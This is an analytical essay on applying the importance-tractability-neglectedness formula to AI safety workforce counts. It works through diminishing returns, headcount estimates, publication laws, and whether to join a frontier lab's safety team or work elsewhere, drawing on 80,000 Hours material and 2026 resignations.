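The usual formula multiplies a problem's importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the version that 80,000 Hours uses, writes out the three factors as fractions, in the same order:

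good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

In a field of N people, one recruit increases resources by 1/N. That is 0.25% in a field of 400 and 0.09% in a field of 1,100.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives logarithmic returns as the most likely pattern, so each doubling of a field does the same amount of good. The total good is then k × ln N, where N is the number of people in the field and k is a constant, and the next person adds about k/N. If doubling the field would solve 1% of the problem, one recruit would solve about 0.0036% of it in a field of 400 and 0.0013% in a field of 1,100.

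The same page has a scale on which a problem scores 12 if one person works on it and 0 if a million people do. Each two-point drop means ten times as many people.

| People in the field | One recruit adds | Value of a recruit, if 400 people = 1 | Score on the 80,000 Hours scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.33 | 7.0 |
| 400 | 0.25% | 1 | 6.8 |
| 1,100 | 0.09% | 0.36 | 5.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.13 | 5.0 |

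### When would a better count change a decision?

Hilton thought his revision from 300 to 400 changed no decision, since the field was highly neglected either way. This is right for choices between whole problems, because the revision moves the score by only a quarter of a point, while importance and tractability are judgement calls that could easily be wrong by two points or more. Spending can also differ enormously between problems. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming.

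But Hilton's reasoning fails when the error is several-fold and the options are close. A researcher choosing between a lab's safety team and an outside group might think that a 1% increase in outside research is worth three times as much as a 1% increase in lab research. McAleese's 2025 figures are 90 technical FTEs at the labs and 514 elsewhere, so she would add 1.1% to lab research or 0.19% to outside research, and should join the lab. If she replaces McAleese's 90 with Olson's 373, she would add only 0.27% at the lab, and should work outside it. The second comparison mixes two definitions of safety staff, but nobody has published both figures under one definition.

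If the count rises because the definition was widened, the next recruit will still achieve as much as before. The tractability estimate has to change instead, because doubling the field now means adding 1,100 people rather than 400. Much of the growth in the non-technical count came from a wider definition, so the fall from 1 to 0.36 in the table overstates any real change.

*Against neglectedness* turns this into an objection to the whole formula. The percentages cancel, leaving only the good done per extra person, so the number of people already in the field seems irrelevant. The algebra is correct, but the separate factors are still useful to someone who finds it easier to guess what doubling a field would achieve than what one more person would, as long as they mean the same field throughout.

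### Do newcomers really achieve less?

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason to expect logarithmic returns. A field might have about as many problems that take 10 units of work as problems that take 100 or 1,000. If so, and if the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, researchers who start with the easy problems will need about ten times as much work for each further gain of the same size.

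Returns are still roughly logarithmic if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the value of further work by 1.4, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, he got a factor of 1.9.

He warns that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next. Alignment could be such a field. *Against neglectedness* gives it as an example of a problem where most of the benefit comes only when the problem is fully solved. If solving it takes a fixed amount of work, each hour contributes equally, however many people already work on it. But nobody knows how much work alignment will take, which weakens this objection to the rule.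 Cotton-Barratt had argued in an earlier post that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty is often logarithmic too.

Returns may also rise before they fall. Feng argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, citing solar energy as an example. If AI safety is still on the early part of such a curve, its recent growth has made the next recruit more valuable. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across a whole problem. If so, a lab team of five might gain more from a sixth member than the formula implies.

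Even where returns diminish, a low headcount can be a poor guide to where to work. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that if other people share your values, are well informed and are reasonably rational, they may have stayed out of a field for a good reason. This concern applies less to the labs, because commercial incentives could keep a safety team small even if a larger one would do a lot of good.

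### Small compared with what?

After Hilton published his estimate, a reader asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. The formula can be used to compare the value of adding one more person to each of two fields, but not to work out how many people would be enough.

McAleese suggested a benchmark in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed about 2,000 researchers on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 3,000 on the Human Genome Project, 2,000 engineers and scientists on the ITER fusion experiment and 3,000 researchers on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

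By this benchmark, the field needs three to five times its 604 technical FTEs. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, it would reach 2,000 in a little over six years and 3,000 in a little over eight. The "few thousand people" in 80,000 Hours' current profile are not all technical researchers. If they were, the field would already be large enough.

The estimate of how many people alignment needs depends largely on which projects it is compared with. McAleese gave two extremes, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 people and Newton's law of gravitation with one. His middle cases also had clearer goals than alignment does, and ITER is still unfinished after 20 years. One reader thought a few thousand people might be enough, but that too few would be much worse than too many.

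Another reader compared AI safety with climate change, citing 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in the UK in 2023 and 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy worldwide. The UK figure is more than 600 times McAleese's total for AI safety. But as someone replied, these are not research jobs. The AI equivalent of people who install solar panels is everyone who puts safety measures into practice, and nobody has counted them.

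*Everything is neglected* argues that almost any cause can look underfunded or overfunded, depending on what you compare it with. It proposes comparing a cause with the realistic alternatives, which for someone choosing a career are the other jobs she could get.

### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount treats researchers as interchangeable, although a few people may produce much of a field's output. Price's law says that about half of a field's publications come from the square root of its number of authors, which would be 20 people in a field of 400 and 33 in a field of 1,100. McAleese switched to Lotka's law in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* after a reader told him it was more accurate:

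Y = C ÷ Xⁿ

Here Y is the number of people who publish X articles, C is the number who publish one, and n is a constant, usually about 2. McAleese found that an n of 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum best. At that value, if 80 people write one post, about 16 write two and about six write three.

He then doubled C and found that the total number of posts doubled. Doubling C in the formula doubles Y for every value of X, so the total has to double if n stays the same. The result therefore isn't evidence about research, and it doesn't show that progress would double. McAleese made the second point himself, saying that more researchers help if they can split the problem into parts. If progress did rise in proportion to headcount, the next person would add as much in a field of 1,100 as in one of 400, and neglectedness wouldn't matter.

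How good someone is at the work can easily matter more than how many people already do it. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median person. Going from 400 to 1,100 people divides the value of a recruit by less than three. Someone who would be exceptional at alignment research and mediocre at policy should therefore give that difference more weight than which field has fewer people.

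Headcounts also omit money and computing power. When a problem receives several kinds of input, 80,000 Hours scores it by the one that makes it look least neglected. A problem with a hundred people working on it would score 8 on headcount alone, but 4 if it also received $1 billion a year, a hundredfold difference in neglectedness. At a lab, much of that money could go to computing. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power and reportedly didn't deliver it, but a count of the team's members wouldn't show the shortfall.

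In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Quadrupling the funding would then double what one more person adds to effective resources. But if the good done rises only with the logarithm of effective resources, funding no longer affects the next person's value, which again falls as 1/N. So the suggestion helps only if returns diminish more slowly than 80,000 Hours thinks likely.

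If AI tools triple the output of every safety researcher, a recruit who gets the same tools still adds 1/N of the total. But if AI systems can do research without a person directing each of them, the total must also include their work. If 600 researchers share the field with AI systems that do as much work as another 1,400, one recruit adds 0.05% to the field's capacity rather than 0.17%. A lab could then add far more by giving its safety team extra computing power.

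Better AI can also make safety work more important, regardless of how many people do it. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that its board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It said that models such as Claude Mythos had improved faster than expected, which raised the expected impact of work on AI.

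### Is a small lab team a reason to join?

People use the small size of lab safety teams to argue both for and against joining one. One recruit makes a team of 15 people 6.7% larger, but that matters only if the team does something outsiders can't, such as testing a model before release. If she would study the same openly available models at the lab as at a university, she adds one person to the field either way.

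The better argument for joining a lab is access, which doesn't depend on how many researchers work there. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024) says that lab researchers may get stronger models, more computing power, and better information and collaborators. It recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance and security. Unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership, it advises against most other jobs there, because their main effect is to speed up the development of dangerous systems.

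Influence is harder to judge. Even a team of 15 in a company of 4,500 can have a lot of leverage if its members are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers whose employers can't easily replace them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation.

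Some of that leverage may belong to capabilities researchers, whom no safety count includes. Executives were also responding to public anger about AI, so the researchers weren't solely responsible. OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a sign that the company tolerates only limited dissent. 80,000 Hours says hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

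A lab's safety work can influence its competitors too. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about when to add safeguards, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents. But competition can undo such commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

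#### The case for working elsewhere

The main objection to joining a lab is that even safety work can help it build powerful AI sooner. RLHF, for example, arguably sped up the whole field. Whether safety work does more good than harm depends on the project, and you can learn almost nothing about that from the size of the team.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours used a headcount to argue for taking a capabilities job. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. The adviser reasoned that one more person would add only 1/6,000 to capabilities work, while the experience could make her much more useful to safety later. But most of those authors don't build frontier models. If 500 people do the work that matters most for speeding up AI, one more adds 0.2%, which is 12 times as much. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it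 to justify unethical work.

Simple headcounts also don't account for replaceability. If a lab has money for 40 safety researchers and would fill every post anyway, a recruit doesn't raise its total to 41. Her contribution at the lab is the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have got the job. That person may do safety research elsewhere, so the field can still grow by one. 80,000 Hours thinks people make too much of replaceability, because an offer suggests that the applicant is better than the next candidate, and high pay and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. None of the counts includes the information about other applicants that you would need to settle this for a particular post.

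The labs can also pay for their own hires. Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, while government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't offer comparable salaries. A good applicant would therefore probably be harder to replace at a government institute, and a donor who wants more safety researchers should usually fund them outside the labs.

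Another advantage of independent groups, universities and governments is that their staff's income doesn't depend on a lab's success. Employers such as government institutes and outside evaluators may worry about applicants who still own shares in a lab. But people can take what they learn at a lab elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

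Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum think 80,000 Hours is too friendly to the labs. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accuses OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of neglecting existential safety, though it allows that some people might still be right to work there. Another critic feared that safety researchers at the labs would have an almost ceremonial role. A reader replied that even a powerless safety researcher could learn what the lab was doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch and blow the whistle if necessary. The critic accepted that whistleblowing could make the difference, but doubted many researchers would do it.

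#### Leaving and staying in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. In his view, both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation (*Scoop*, 2026).

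Coxon worked on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, so his departure took one person from capabilities work and none from safety. According to The Next Web, he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. Hiring more safety researchers might not make it adequate.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he believed that Anthropic was trying its best. Someone who shares that belief could see the lack of a plan as a reason to join his team, while someone with Coxon's view of the race could see it as a reason to leave the industry, even if they agree on how many people work there.
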